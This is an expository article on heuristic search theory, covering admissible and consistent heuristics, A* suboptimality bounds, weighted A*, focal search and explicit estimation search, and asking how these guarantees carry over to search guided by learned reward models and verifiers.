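# What heuristic search theory says about bounding failures of search against learned verifiers

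## Search, heuristics and learned verifiers

Heuristic search is a branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a short path through a very large set of possibilities, using an estimate of the remaining distance. Its basic theorems date from the 1960s and give guarantees about the quality of the path even when the estimate is inexact. In the 2020s, developers of language models began to build similar systems, in which a model writes many candidate answers or next steps and a learned score decides which to keep. That score is also an estimate and is sometimes wrong. Whether the old theorems apply to it depends on how the search uses it.

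### Search problems

A search problem has states, edges that lead from one state to another, a cost for each edge, a start state, and at least one goal state. The cost of a path is the sum of its edge costs, and the task is to find the lowest-cost path from the start to a goal. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) formulates the problem this way and requires every edge to cost at least some fixed positive amount, since otherwise an infinite path could have a finite total cost.

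Their example is a road map, where the states are towns, the edges are roads, and the cost of a road is its length. Suppose two roads lead out of the starting town, one of 30 km to Mill and one of 60 km to Ford. The destination is 60 km from Mill and 45 km from Ford, so the best route runs through Mill and measures 90 km, against 105 km through Ford. A route planner that has just started has only the two roads out of the starting town and neither of these totals.

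For every state s that it reaches, the planner records g(s), the lowest cost of any path to s found so far. It also needs a heuristic, h(s), which estimates the remaining cost from s to the nearest goal. The true remaining cost, h*(s), is normally unknown. The sum f(s) = g(s) + h(s) estimates the total cost of a path from the start to a goal through s.

On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination. Suppose this is 55 km from Mill and 35 km from Ford. Then f(Mill) = 30 + 55 = 85 and f(Ford) = 60 + 35 = 95. A* (pronounced "A star"), the best-known algorithm in the field, always expands the state with the lowest f, meaning that it lists the roads out of that state. It therefore expands Mill and finds a 90 km route to the destination, where h is 0 and f is 90. Since 90 is lower than Ford's 95, A* stops without examining the roads beyond Ford. Greedy best-first search,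 a cruder method, ignores g and expands the state with the lowest h. It goes to Ford, which is closer to the destination in a straight line, and returns the 105 km route.

A state can also be something other than a place. For a Rubik's Cube, a state is an arrangement of the coloured pieces and an edge is a turn of one face. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) gives the number of arrangements as about 4.33 × 10^19. That graph is too large for a computer to store, so the program generates it by expanding one state at a time. A good heuristic matters because it keeps the number of expansions down.

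### Admissible and consistent heuristics

A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, that is, if h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s. Straight-line distance qualifies, because no road between two towns is shorter than the straight line. (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael used the word for algorithms: an admissible algorithm is one guaranteed to find a cheapest path. Later writers extended it to the heuristics that give A* this property.)

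A heuristic can be admissible without being accurate. For example, one that returns zero everywhere is admissible but gives the search no guidance. Useful admissible heuristics usually come from solving an easier version of the problem, as the textbook section *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* explains. Straight-line distance is the exact answer for a driver who may leave the road. That driver could also take any real route, so the straight-line distance is never longer than the shortest real route. Similarly, considering only the eight corner pieces of the Rubik's Cube leaves about 88 million arrangements, few enough to compute the exact distance for each and store it in a table called a pattern database. The entries never exceed the number of turns that the full cube needs.

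Consistency is a stricter condition, and it concerns neighbours. A heuristic is consistent if, for every edge from a to b with cost c(a, b),

h(a) ≤ c(a, b) + h(b).

Consistency means that the estimate never drops along an edge by more than the edge's cost. If h is also zero at every goal, a consistent heuristic is admissible, because summing the inequality over the edges of a lowest-cost path to the goal shows that h(s) is at most the cost of that path. An admissible heuristic need not be consistent. Suppose the estimate is 75 km at the starting town and 10 km at Mill, and the true distances to the goal are 90 km and 60 km. Neither estimate exceeds the true distance, so neither violates admissibility, but the estimate falls by 65 km along a 30 km road.

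The heuristic may also be a neural network trained on examples of states and their distances. The designer then doesn't need to find a suitable easier problem, and the network can estimate distances for states that weren't in the examples. But all states share the same parameters, so an adjustment made for one state changes the estimates for many others, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "both powerful and risky". No argument like the one about the straight line supports the network's estimates either. Subtracting a safety margin from every estimate can help with admissibility but not with consistency, because, as *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) points out, this lowers the estimates for two neighbouring states equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

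### Reward models and other verifiers

A program can add up the lengths of roads, but a summary of a news article or a piece of advice has no comparable quantity to add up, so developers train a network to supply a number. A reward model is a network trained to score answers in place of a human or an exact test. From here on, "verifier" means anything that scores or accepts answers, whether learned or exact. The literature doesn't always distinguish the two terms. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), notes that reward models are often called verifier models.

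One common way to train a reward model starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either a mark. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a network whose scores r̂ were to predict the choices by the formula

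P(A preferred to B) = exp r̂(A) / (exp r̂(A) + exp r̂(B)),

where r̂(A) is the predicted reward added up over clip A. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it works like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. A lead of one point means that people should prefer the clip about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. Adding ten points to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so human comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to average zero, which was sensible for their purposes, but they could have chosen another zero point. A distance in kilometres has a fixed zero.

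Where answers are right or wrong, a verifier can be trained on whether each answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this for school arithmetic problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. For each training problem, they drew 100 solutions from a language model and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Survey writers call this an outcome verifier because its labels depend only on the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions labelled correct reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

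A process verifier scores partial answers, usually one reasoning step at a time. Liu and colleagues distinguish two things that such a score can mean. It may estimate the chance that a solution continuing from this step will end in a correct answer, or it may indicate whether the step itself is logically sound. These can differ, since a valid step may not help reach the answer. Only the first kind of score resembles h in classical search, because h is also a forecast about the rest of the path, whereas soundness is a property of what has already been written.

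Exact checkers involve no learning. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules, a unit test runs a program and compares its output with the expected one, and an answer key is used to check whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is correct. These checkers apply a written specification exactly, but the specification may be inadequate, so a program can pass a thin set of tests and still be broken. Exact checkers are unavailable for much of what people want from language models, which is the main reason for training reward models.

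### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

Heuristic search minimises cost, while systems with reward models maximise a score, so "overestimate" has different implications in the two literatures. An overestimate makes a good path look bad in heuristic search, but it makes a bad answer look good when a reward model provides the score.

It is safer to name an error by its effect. An optimistic error makes an option look better than it is, through a cost estimate that is too low (h(s) < h*(s)) or a reward estimate that is too high (r̂(y) > r*(y)). Here r*(y) is the true reward of the answer y, meaning the quality that is actually wanted. A pessimistic error makes an option look worse than it is, through a cost estimate that is too high or a reward estimate that is too low. An admissible heuristic makes no pessimistic errors, but it may make optimistic errors of any size.

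The definition carries over to rewards with the inequality reversed. In *Max Is More than Min*, Stern, Kiesel and colleagues (2014) call a heuristic admissible for reward maximization if it is an upper bound on the remaining reward. They also warn that maximization differs from minimization by more than a change of sign. Extending a path never improves it in a shortest-path problem but can in a longest-path problem, and several standard algorithms fail as a result.

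A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so its error on a single answer can be called optimistic or pessimistic only once a zero is chosen. The ranking of two answers does not depend on that choice. The model ranks a worse answer above a better one when the worse answer's error, meaning its score minus its true value, exceeds the better answer's error by more than the true gap in value.

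### Guiding the search and choosing the answer

Suppose the heuristic in the road map example overestimates the remaining distance from Mill as 80 km, when the true distance is 60. This raises f(Mill) to 110, so A* expands Ford first, whose f is 95. It then finds the destination at 105 km and stops, because 105 is less than 110. The bad estimate has made the search miss the better route, but the route it returns does reach the destination, and its reported length of 105 km is correct.

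In the classical algorithms, the heuristic's values affect only the choice of which state to expand next, as Sakaue and Oki (2022) observe in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*. The map shows whether a state is a goal, and g is the cost of the path to it. An admissible heuristic is zero at a goal, because the remaining cost there is zero and costs are never negative, so f = g + h equals g when a finished path is up for acceptance. Thayer and Ruml (2010) went further by using inadmissible estimates to order the search and admissible ones to guarantee the quality of the solution.

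The same arrangement is possible with a language model. The search can use a learned score to choose which proof steps to try, and a proof checker to test whether the result is a proof. If the score is poor, the search may take too long or find nothing, but it will not return an invalid proof.

The simplest search procedure without a checker is best-of-n, which is also very common. It draws n answers from a language model (the base model) and returns the one with the highest learned score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 solutions to each test problem. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case, in which an imperfect reward model r̂ stands in for an unknown true reward r*. The true reward might be human approval, or whether a proof checker would accept the answer, but best-of-n never uses it in either case. If one answer has a true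 reward of 0.9 and a learned score of 0.8, and another has a true reward of 0.1 and a learned score of 0.95, best-of-n returns the second and reports 0.95. It has no equivalent of g and never replaces the estimate with a measurement.

A learned score may only guide the search, with an exact test deciding what counts as a solution and what it cost, or it may also choose the answer. The algorithm's outward form does not show which. Liu and colleagues describe tree searches over reasoning steps in which the reward model scores branches to direct the expansion and then also picks the finished answer. Such a system can look very much like A* until its last line. If an exact checker replaced the reward model only on that line, the learned score would just guide the search, as in the road map example.

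The theorems about A* and its relatives concern scores used to guide search. They bound suboptimality, the gap in value between the returned solution and the best one, in terms of the errors in the heuristic h. People who build on reward models worry about overoptimization, in which more search raises the learned score and lowers the true reward. This failure arises when the score is used to choose the solution. Can theorems proved for the first case bound failures in the second, and if not, what would have to replace admissibility?

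## What A* and its relatives guarantee when the heuristic is wrong

A* returns a lowest-cost path if its heuristic is admissible. If the heuristic is inadmissible, the path may cost more, but the excess is at most the heuristic's largest overestimate on a lowest-cost path. Both results follow from a lemma about A*'s bookkeeping that holds for any heuristic.

### How A* runs

A* sorts the states it has reached into two lists. The open list holds the states that it has yet to expand, and the closed list holds the states that it has expanded. For each state it records g and a pointer to the previous state on the cheapest path found so far. At first the open list contains only the start state, with g = 0. A* then repeats three steps:

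1. Select the open state with the lowest f = g + h. If several states tie, prefer a goal.
2. If the selected state is a goal, stop, and recover the path by following the pointers back to the start.
3. Otherwise expand the state. Move it to the closed list and compute, for each neighbour, the cost of reaching it by this route. If the neighbour is new, or if this cost is below its recorded g, record the new cost and pointer and put the neighbour on the open list.

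Step 3 sometimes moves a state from the closed list back to the open list, which is called reopening. In an example from *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, the start has an edge of cost 3 to one state and an edge of cost 7 to another. When A* expands the first state, it finds an edge of cost 3 to the second, whose g falls from 7 to 6. If A* had already expanded the second state, every path cost it had computed from there would be 1 too high, and it would have to expand that state again to correct them. Reopening never happens with a consistent heuristic, because A* then expands a state only after finding a lowest-cost path to it.

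The stopping rule matters too. A* stops when it selects a goal from the open list, which may be long after it first reaches one. The goal stays on the list while another open state has a lower f, because a better path may run through that state.

### Why an admissible heuristic gives an optimal path

Let C* be the cost of an optimal path from the start to a goal, and let g*(v) be the lowest cost of reaching v from the start. For every state v on an optimal path, g*(v) + h*(v) = C*.

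Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's proof begins with the lemma that, until A* selects a goal, every optimal path contains at least one open state v with an exact g, meaning that g(v) = g*(v).

Before the first expansion, this is true of the start state, whose g is 0. Afterwards the start is closed. Let v be the furthest state along the optimal path that is closed and has an exact g. A* hasn't selected a goal yet, so v isn't the goal and the path continues to some next state u. When A* last expanded v, it found a path to u costing g*(v) + c(v, u). This equals g*(u) because the edge lies on an optimal path, so g(u) is exact. If u were closed, it would be a closed state with an exact g further along than v, which contradicts the choice of v. So u is open, and the lemma holds.

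This argument uses reopening to ensure that A* last expanded v with v's current g. If A* did not re-expand a closed state after finding a better path to it, the improvement might never reach u.

Now suppose that h is admissible and that A* selects a goal with g = C. Just before this, the lemma supplies an open state v on the optimal path with an exact g, and

f(v) = g*(v) + h(v) ≤ g*(v) + h*(v) = C*.

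A* selected the goal, so f(goal) ≤ f(v). The heuristic is zero at a goal, so f(goal) = C. Therefore C ≤ C*, and since no path costs less than C*, the path is optimal.

The last step is to show that A* stops. Every edge costs at least a fixed δ, so any state more than C*/δ steps from the start has a g above C*. A* won't expand such a state while an open state has an f of C* or less. Only finitely many states lie within C*/δ steps, and finitely many paths lead to each of them, so A* can't keep reopening them forever.

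### What an overestimate can cost

That proof uses admissibility only in the inequality for f(v). The lemma doesn't involve h, so it still holds when h is inadmissible, and we only need to find how large f(v) can get.

*The Heuristic Search under Conditions of Error* (Harris, 1974) gives an early guarantee. If h never exceeds h* by more than a constant e, then f(v) is at most C* + e, so A* returns a path costing at most C* + e. This bound can be loose because e has to cover the whole graph. A network that is accurate almost everywhere but overestimates by 50 at one obscure state has e = 50, even if no sensible path goes near that state.

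Futuhi and Sturtevant proved a tighter theorem, in which only the states on an optimal path count. For A* with reopening,

C − C* ≤ the largest value of h(v) − h*(v) among the states v on an optimal path.

The proof takes a few lines once the lemma is in hand. When A* selects the goal, some open state v on the optimal path has an exact g. Its f is

f(v) = g*(v) + h(v) = g*(v) + h*(v) + h(v) − h*(v) = C* + (h(v) − h*(v)).

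Since A* selected the goal, C ≤ f(v). Subtracting C* from both sides gives C − C* ≤ h(v) − h*(v), which is at most the largest value of h − h* on the path.

At the goal, h − h* is zero, so the largest value is never negative. If h is admissible, the largest value is zero, and the theorem reduces to the classical one. If several optimal paths exist, the bound applies to each, and the path whose largest overestimate is smallest gives the best guarantee.

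### A four-edge example

Suppose that a start S has two routes to a goal G. The edge from S to A costs 4 and the edge from A to G costs 6, for a total of 10. The edge from S to B costs 5 and the edge from B to G costs 7, for a total of 12. The heuristic has a pessimistic error of 3 at A and an optimistic error of 1 at B:

| State | g | h | h* | f = g + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 6 | 13 |
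| B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

After expanding S, A* expands B, which has a lower f than A, and reaches G with g = 12. Because h(G) = 0, f(G) is also 12. The open list now holds A with f = 13 and G with f = 12, so A* selects G and returns the route through B. The loss is 2, which is within the bound of 3.

The loss is below the bound because the only alternative to the best route happens to be just 2 worse. If h(A) were 100, the bound would be 94 and the loss would still be 2. A smaller error does no damage at all. With h(A) = 7.5, f(A) is 11.5, so A* expands A before it would select G at 12, and it finds the 10 route. At h(A) = 8 the two f-values tie at 12, A* prefers the goal, and the loss of 2 equals the bound exactly, which means that nobody can lower the bound in general. (The written proof by Futuhi and Sturtevant has a strict inequality at the step where A* selects the goal. This tie breaks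 it, but the theorem needs only the weak inequality.)

### Errors that cost only time

If h(A) is corrected to 6, A* returns the optimal route however wrong h(B) is. With h(B) = 0, A* expands B first and reaches G at a cost of 12. But f(A) is 10, so A* expands A next and lowers g(G) to 10, having wasted one expansion on B. With h(B) = 1000, A* goes straight through A and never expands B.

An underestimate never makes h − h* positive, and an error at a state off the optimal path doesn't appear in the theorem's bound. A* therefore returns an optimal path if at least one optimal path has no overestimates, however wrong the heuristic is elsewhere.

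Errors off the path can affect the result once there is an overestimate on it. In the original example, raising h(B) from 6 to 9 would make f(B) 14, and the two errors would cancel out: A* would expand A first and find the best route. Errors off the path therefore affect how much of the permitted loss occurs, but they can't raise the limit.

However, A* can take far too long. *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph* (Pohl, 1970) related the efficiency of a search to the accuracy of its heuristic. In the extreme case, where h = 0 everywhere, A* expands every state that is closer to the start than the nearest goal is. This is tolerable on a road map, but on a Rubik's Cube the program runs out of memory and returns nothing. The theorem covers only the solutions that A* returns, and an optimistic heuristic may well prevent it from returning any.

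Optimistic errors are harmless to quality because h is zero at a goal, so f contains no estimate when A* selects one. (The path that A* reads off from the pointers may even cost less than the recorded g, if A* has since improved an early stretch of it, but never more.)

Without the zero, the protection fails. If the goal that A* selects has some other heuristic value, the comparison with v becomes C + h(goal) ≤ f(v), and the bound becomes

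C − C* ≤ (h(v) − h*(v)) − h(goal).

Sakaue and Oki keep this last term in their own analysis. A negative h(goal) is an optimistic error about a finished path, and it adds directly to the permitted loss. Suppose that the two routes in the example end at different goals, that h(A) is correct at 6, that h(B) is 0, and that the goal beyond B has a heuristic value of −3. A* expands B, reaches this goal at a cost of 12 with f = 9, and stops there because f(A) is 10. A* has returned the worse route even though no heuristic value is an overestimate. The same problem applies to reward models that choose the answer, because their scores for finished answers are also estimates.

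### Searching without reopening

Some programs never reopen a state, because reopening can take a very long time. *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search* (Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, 2014) cites a family of graphs, found by Alberto Martelli in 1977, on which A* with an admissible but inconsistent heuristic may need a number of expansions exponential in the number of states. Without reopening, A* expands each state at most once.

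The price is that a state may keep a g that is too high. A* might expand a state by a poor path, close it, and later find the good path too late to use it. The quality of the solution then depends on the heuristic's inconsistency, which Valenzano and colleagues define for an edge from a to b as

INC(a, b) = max(h(a) − h(b) − c(a, b), 0).

An edge's INC is the amount by which the estimate drops beyond the edge's cost. They proved that, without reopening, C − C* is at most the sum of INC over the edges of an optimal path, excluding the first edge because A* always expands the start first, whatever its estimate.

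Their proof splits the loss at an open state v on the optimal path. Part of the loss is the overestimate at v, h(v) − h*(v). Each edge (a, b) on the rest of the path satisfies h(a) − h(b) − c(a, b) ≤ INC(a, b). Summing the left side over these edges cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves h(v) − h*(v), so the overestimate is at most the total inconsistency of the edges from v to the goal.

The other part is the error in g(v). If A* expands a state b on the path while an earlier state a is still open, then g(b) + h(b) ≤ g(a) + h(a). So the error in g(b) exceeds the error in g(a) by at most h(a) − h(b) minus the true cost from a to b, which is again at most the inconsistency between a and b. Repeating this along the path bounds the error in g(v) by the inconsistency before v. Adding the two parts gives the sum.

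Sakaue and Oki showed that this bound also holds when A* reopens states. They needed a new proof because reopening occasionally makes a solution worse. With reopening, however, the bound from Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem is at least as good and can be much better. For example, suppose an optimal path runs from the start through A, B, C and D to the goal, and every edge costs 10. The true remaining costs at A, B, C and D are 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the estimates are 40, 20, 20 and 0. No estimate is too high, so the loss with reopening is zero. But the estimate falls by 20 from A to B and again from C to D, exceeding the edge cost by 10 each time. The summed inconsistency is therefore 20, and a search without reopening could lose that much.

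Valenzano and colleagues also constructed graphs on which the loss comes arbitrarily close to their bound. So an admissible heuristic guarantees an optimal path only if the search reopens states. They found that without reopening, the cost of the path grows in the worst case with the square of the optimal cost.

### Weighted A*

All these bounds are hard to use in practice, because computing the largest overestimate on an optimal path requires an optimal path and the true costs along it, which is the information the search is meant to find. The theorems explain why A* tolerates certain errors, but a program can't use them to report how good a particular answer is. Bounded-suboptimal search does provide a guarantee that the program can report. The user picks a factor w of at least 1, and the program returns a solution that costs at most w times the optimum.

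The oldest method of this kind is weighted A*, credited to Pohl, which runs A* with f = g + w·h. The larger weight on h makes the search favour states that seem close to a goal, which usually makes it faster.

The factor w follows from the theorem about overestimates. Weighted A* is just A* with the inadmissible heuristic w·h. If h itself is admissible, then at every state v on an optimal path

w·h(v) − h*(v) ≤ w·h*(v) − h*(v) = (w − 1)·h*(v) ≤ (w − 1)·C*.

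The loss is therefore at most (w − 1)·C*, and the solution costs at most w·C*.

If h is inadmissible, the same calculation shows how the guarantee degrades. Suppose h exceeds h* by up to e on the optimal path. Then w·h − h* is at most (w − 1)·C* + w·e, and the solution costs at most w·C* + w·e, so the weight also multiplies the error. If h can instead be up to k times h*, the guaranteed factor becomes w·k. For example, with a weight of 1.5 and a network that overestimates by up to 20%, the factor is 1.8. Usually nobody knows how far the network overestimates, and then the user has no guarantee.

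When h is consistent, weighted A* keeps its suboptimality factor of w even without reopening nodes. Since h(a) − h(b) ≤ c(a, b), the inconsistency of w·h on an edge is at most (w − 1)·c(a, b). The sum over an optimal path is at most (w − 1)·C*, so the bound of Valenzano and colleagues again gives the factor w.

This is an advantage because weighting makes even a consistent heuristic inconsistent, which can cause search to reopen many nodes. Valenzano and colleagues measured the effect on 35,360 path-finding problems, using ten 512 × 512 grid maps with obstacles in 40% of the cells. A* needed about 36,000 expansions per problem. The table shows weighted A*'s expansions as a multiple of that figure.

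| Weight w | With reopening | Without reopening |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3.28 | 0.30 |

With reopening and a weight of 10, 91% of weighted A*'s expansions were repeats. Weighted A*, which is meant to be faster than A*, took over three times as many expansions.

On ordinary problems, weighted A* usually finds solutions that cost much less than its worst-case bound of w times the optimal cost. The anonymous, undated paper *Learning Neural Priority Functions for Search-based Planning using Sufficient Conditions* reports averages over 100 problems in each domain with w = 3. On two-dimensional grids, weighted A* without reopening returned paths that cost 1.14 times as much as those of A*, with 7% of the expansions. On a 24-tile sliding puzzle, the figures were 1.60 times and 32%.

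### Focal search

Weighted A* uses the same heuristic to order the search and to support the guarantee, so using an inadmissible estimate to improve the ordering undermines the guarantee. In 1982, Judea Pearl and Jin Kim introduced a method, now called focal search or A*ε, that uses an admissible h for the guarantee and can use any other function to choose which nodes to expand.

At each step, focal search finds f_min, the lowest value of f = g + h on the open list. It then forms a focal list of all open states with f ≤ w·f_min and expands the one that the second function ranks best. It stops when it takes a goal from the focal list.

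The lemma about open states on an optimal path doesn't depend on the order in which A* expands states, so it holds here too, provided that the search reopens states. Some open state v on an optimal path has an exact g, and since h is admissible, f(v) ≤ C*. Hence f_min ≤ C*. A goal on the focal list has f = g ≤ w·f_min ≤ w·C*, which proves the factor w. The proof doesn't use the second function, so the bound holds for any choice of it, including a neural network or a random number generator.

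The four-edge example shows this if the bad estimates, 9 for A and 6 for B, serve as the second function and an admissible heuristic gives h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 6. Then f(A) = 9 and f(B) = 11, so f_min = 9. With w = 1.3, the focal list includes states with f up to 11.7, so both A and B qualify. B has the lower bad estimate, so the search expands it first and reaches G at a cost of 12. That is above 11.7, so G stays off the focal list, which now contains only A. The search must then expand A, and it finds the route costing 10.

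With w = 1.4 the limit is 12.6, so the search immediately returns the route costing 12. Since the search has established that no solution costs less than 9, it can report that this route costs at most 12/9, or about 1.33, times the optimum. The true ratio is 1.2, because the optimum is 10, but the search ends without determining that value.

Araneda, Greco and Baier (2021), in *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search*, used a learned policy as the second function. A policy is a network that recommends the next move but doesn't estimate cost. Following it without search is fragile. If a policy for the 15-puzzle picks an optimal move 95% of the time, the chance that it makes 50 optimal moves in a row is 0.95^50, or under 8%. In focal search, the policy only orders the focal list. One of their most successful versions ranked first the paths that had departed least often from the policy's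 first choice. In tests on several puzzles, using artificial policies whose accuracy they could set, focal search needed fewer expansions and found better solutions than weighted A* once the policy was more than 80% accurate. For stacking blocks, 70% was enough. A less accurate policy could lose this advantage, but the solution's cost was still at most w times the optimal cost.

### Explicit estimation search

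Focal search is very slow in many domains, a problem Thayer and Ruml (2010) set out to fix in *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information*. Admissible heuristics mostly underestimate, so f tends to rise along a path as real costs replace estimates. The states closest to a goal therefore tend to have the highest f on the focal list, and their neighbours often have an f too high to get on it. The search loses time because it keeps emptying the list and going back to shallow states to refill it.

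Their alternative, explicit estimation search, uses three estimates. One is an ordinary admissible heuristic h. The second, ĥ, is meant to be as accurate as possible and may overestimate, and f̂ = g + ĥ is the corresponding estimate of the total cost. The third, d̂, estimates how many steps remain, which differs from the remaining cost when some edges cost more than others. Before each expansion, the search goes through these choices in order:

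1. Among the open states whose f̂ is within a factor w of the lowest f̂, take the one with the smallest d̂. Expand it if its f̂ is at most w·f_min.
2. Failing that, take the open state with the lowest f̂, and expand it if its f̂ is at most w·f_min.
3. Failing that, expand the open state with the lowest f.

The first choice leads toward the nearest goal that looks good enough, and the second toward what looks like the best solution. The third isn't meant to find a solution quickly, but it can raise f_min, which makes the other two choices possible again. The first two use f̂, which doesn't rise systematically along a path, so a state near a goal isn't at a disadvantage for being deep.

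Thayer and Ruml proved the factor w on the assumption that ĥ is never below h, which a designer can arrange by taking the larger of the two. Under the first two choices, the state n that the search expands satisfies

f(n) ≤ f̂(n) ≤ w·f_min ≤ w·C*,

and under the third, f(n) is f_min itself. If n is a goal, f(n) is the cost of the solution. The middle inequality is a test that the program carries out with f_min, so a wild value of ĥ can fail the test and waste time, but it can't get a bad solution through.

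They also showed how to obtain ĥ without training in advance. If h were perfect, a state and its best neighbour would have the same f. In practice f rises from one to the other, and the rise measures the error in h over that step. The program averages these errors as it searches, multiplies the average by the estimated number of steps to go, and adds the result to h. In tests on six kinds of problem, including sliding tiles, robot navigation and the travelling salesman problem, explicit estimation search performed best overall of the methods they compared.

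A simpler way to use an inadmissible estimate safely is to cap f̂ at w·f. At a state on an optimal path with an exact g, the capped value is at most w·C*, so the usual argument shows that the solution is within a factor w of optimal. But if ĥ is far above h, the cap applies nearly everywhere, and the search orders states by w·f, which is the same order A* uses. It then takes as long as A* and still doesn't prove that its solution is optimal.

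### What the certificate requires

Focal search and explicit estimation search certify a solution by comparing its cost with f_min. The cost must be measured, and f_min must be a lower bound on the optimal cost. That bound can't come from the learned score that orders the search unless someone has proved the score admissible.

Suppose a designer ignores this and uses the bad estimates in the four-edge example for both jobs. Then f(A) = 13 and f(B) = 11, so the search expands B and reaches G at a cost of 12, when f_min is also 12. Because f_min is computed from the same bad estimates, the ratio is 12/12 and the program certifies the route as optimal, although a route costing 10 exists.

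Shortest-path problems always have a trusted bound, because h = 0 is admissible, but it is very weak. In the same example, it makes f(A) 4 and f(B) 5. Even with w = 2, a search that expands B first and finds the route costing 12 cannot return it, because f_min is 4 and the limit is therefore 8. It must expand A before it can return anything. In a large graph, f_min would rise slowly as the search expanded nearby states, and proving the bound could take nearly as long as an exhaustive search. A learned score can help the program find a good solution quickly, but how quickly it can certify that solution depends on how strong the trusted bound is.

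## How far learned heuristics can be made admissible

A learned heuristic could supply the lower bound a certificate needs if it were provably admissible. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a heuristic, because it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally.

### Why regression overestimates

Networks that output numbers are usually trained to minimise the squared error, which here is the average of (h(s) − h*(s))² over the training states. Suppose the network can't distinguish two states whose true distances are 8 and 12. The estimate with the lowest squared error is 10, which is 2 too high for the first state. A network has far fewer parameters than a large puzzle has states, so its estimates are compromises like this throughout the state space.

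Training a model on the values of an admissible heuristic doesn't make the model admissible. In *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023) call the result "merely a noisy, inadmissible copy" of the original. They point out that minimising squared error amounts to assuming that the true cost follows a bell curve centred on the estimate. Half of a bell curve lies below its centre, so under this assumption the estimate exceeds the true cost about half the time.

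Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (2019), trained a heuristic by regression for a solver called DeepCubeA. They had no table of true distances for the whole cube, so they scrambled a solved cube by a random number of turns and computed a target for each resulting state s from the network's own estimates, J:

J′(s) = the lowest value of 1 + J(s′) among the states s′ one turn away.

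They then adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between J(s) and J′(s). Since J′ is zero at the solved cube, accurate values spread outwards from there as training continues.

DeepCubeA's search ordered states by f = λg + h, with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing by λ doesn't change the order, so this is weighted A* with w = 1/λ. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them, a solution two moves longer for 36.4%, and one four moves longer for 3.3%. On average, its solutions were about 0.86 moves longer than the shortest.

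These results are good, but they don't guarantee anything about the next cube. The bound for weighted A* depends on how far h overestimates, which nobody knew. DeepCubeA also expanded states in large batches to use its graphics processors fully, and it accepted a goal as soon as one appeared in a batch. *Optimal Search with Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that such a search can miss its suboptimality bound, because it may expand a goal while states with a lower f are still waiting to be expanded. An admissible heuristic alone would therefore not have given DeepCubeA a guarantee.

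### Penalising overestimates

The obvious fix is to penalize overestimates more heavily during training. Marco Ernandes and Marco Gori did this for the 15-puzzle in 2004, using positions with known optimal solutions. They called the resulting heuristics "likely-admissible", meaning admissible with some probability.

A simple loss of this kind multiplies the squared error by a factor α whenever the estimate is too high. The best estimate for the two indistinguishable states is then (12 + 8α)/(1 + α), which is 10 for α = 1, about 8.36 for α = 10, and about 8.04 for α = 100. It stays above 8 for every finite α, so the penalty reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

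Futuhi and Sturtevant treat the task as classification instead. When every move costs the same, distances are whole numbers, and the network can output a probability p_k for each possible distance k. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_{h*}, which depends only on the probability given to the correct distance. Their Cross-Entropy Admissibility loss, averaged over the training states, is

−log( Σ_{k=1}^{h*} (k/h*)^β · p_k ) − η·log p_{h*}.

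The sum includes the probability assigned to the correct distance and to every shorter one, with less weight on distances further below the correct one. It excludes probability on longer distances. A smaller β reduces the penalty for low estimates, and the second term, with a small weight η, pulls the network back towards the exact distance.

For example, suppose the true distance is 8 and the network gives it a probability of 0.6. Cross-entropy is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 is on 7 or on 9. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the new loss is about 0.06 if the 0.4 is on 7 and 0.52 if it is on 9.

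They tested the loss by compressing pattern databases for the Rubik's Cube into small networks, including the one for the eight corners and one for seven of the edges. For comparison, they compressed each table in the classical way, by grouping entries and keeping only the lowest value in each group, which never causes an overestimate.

| Database | Version | Size (MB) | Average estimate | Share of states overestimated |
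|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-edge | Original table | 255 | 8.51 | 0 |
| 7-edge | Network, cross-entropy | 3.75 | 8.44 | 1.4 × 10⁻² |
| 7-edge | Network, new loss | 3.75 | 7.45 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7-edge | Compressed table | 3.65 | 6.83 | 0 |
| 8-corner | Original table | 44 | 8.76 | 0 |
| 8-corner | Network, cross-entropy | 1.89 | 8.76 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 8-corner | Network, new loss | 1.89 | 8.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
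| 8-corner | Compressed table | 1.91 | 6.84 | 0 |

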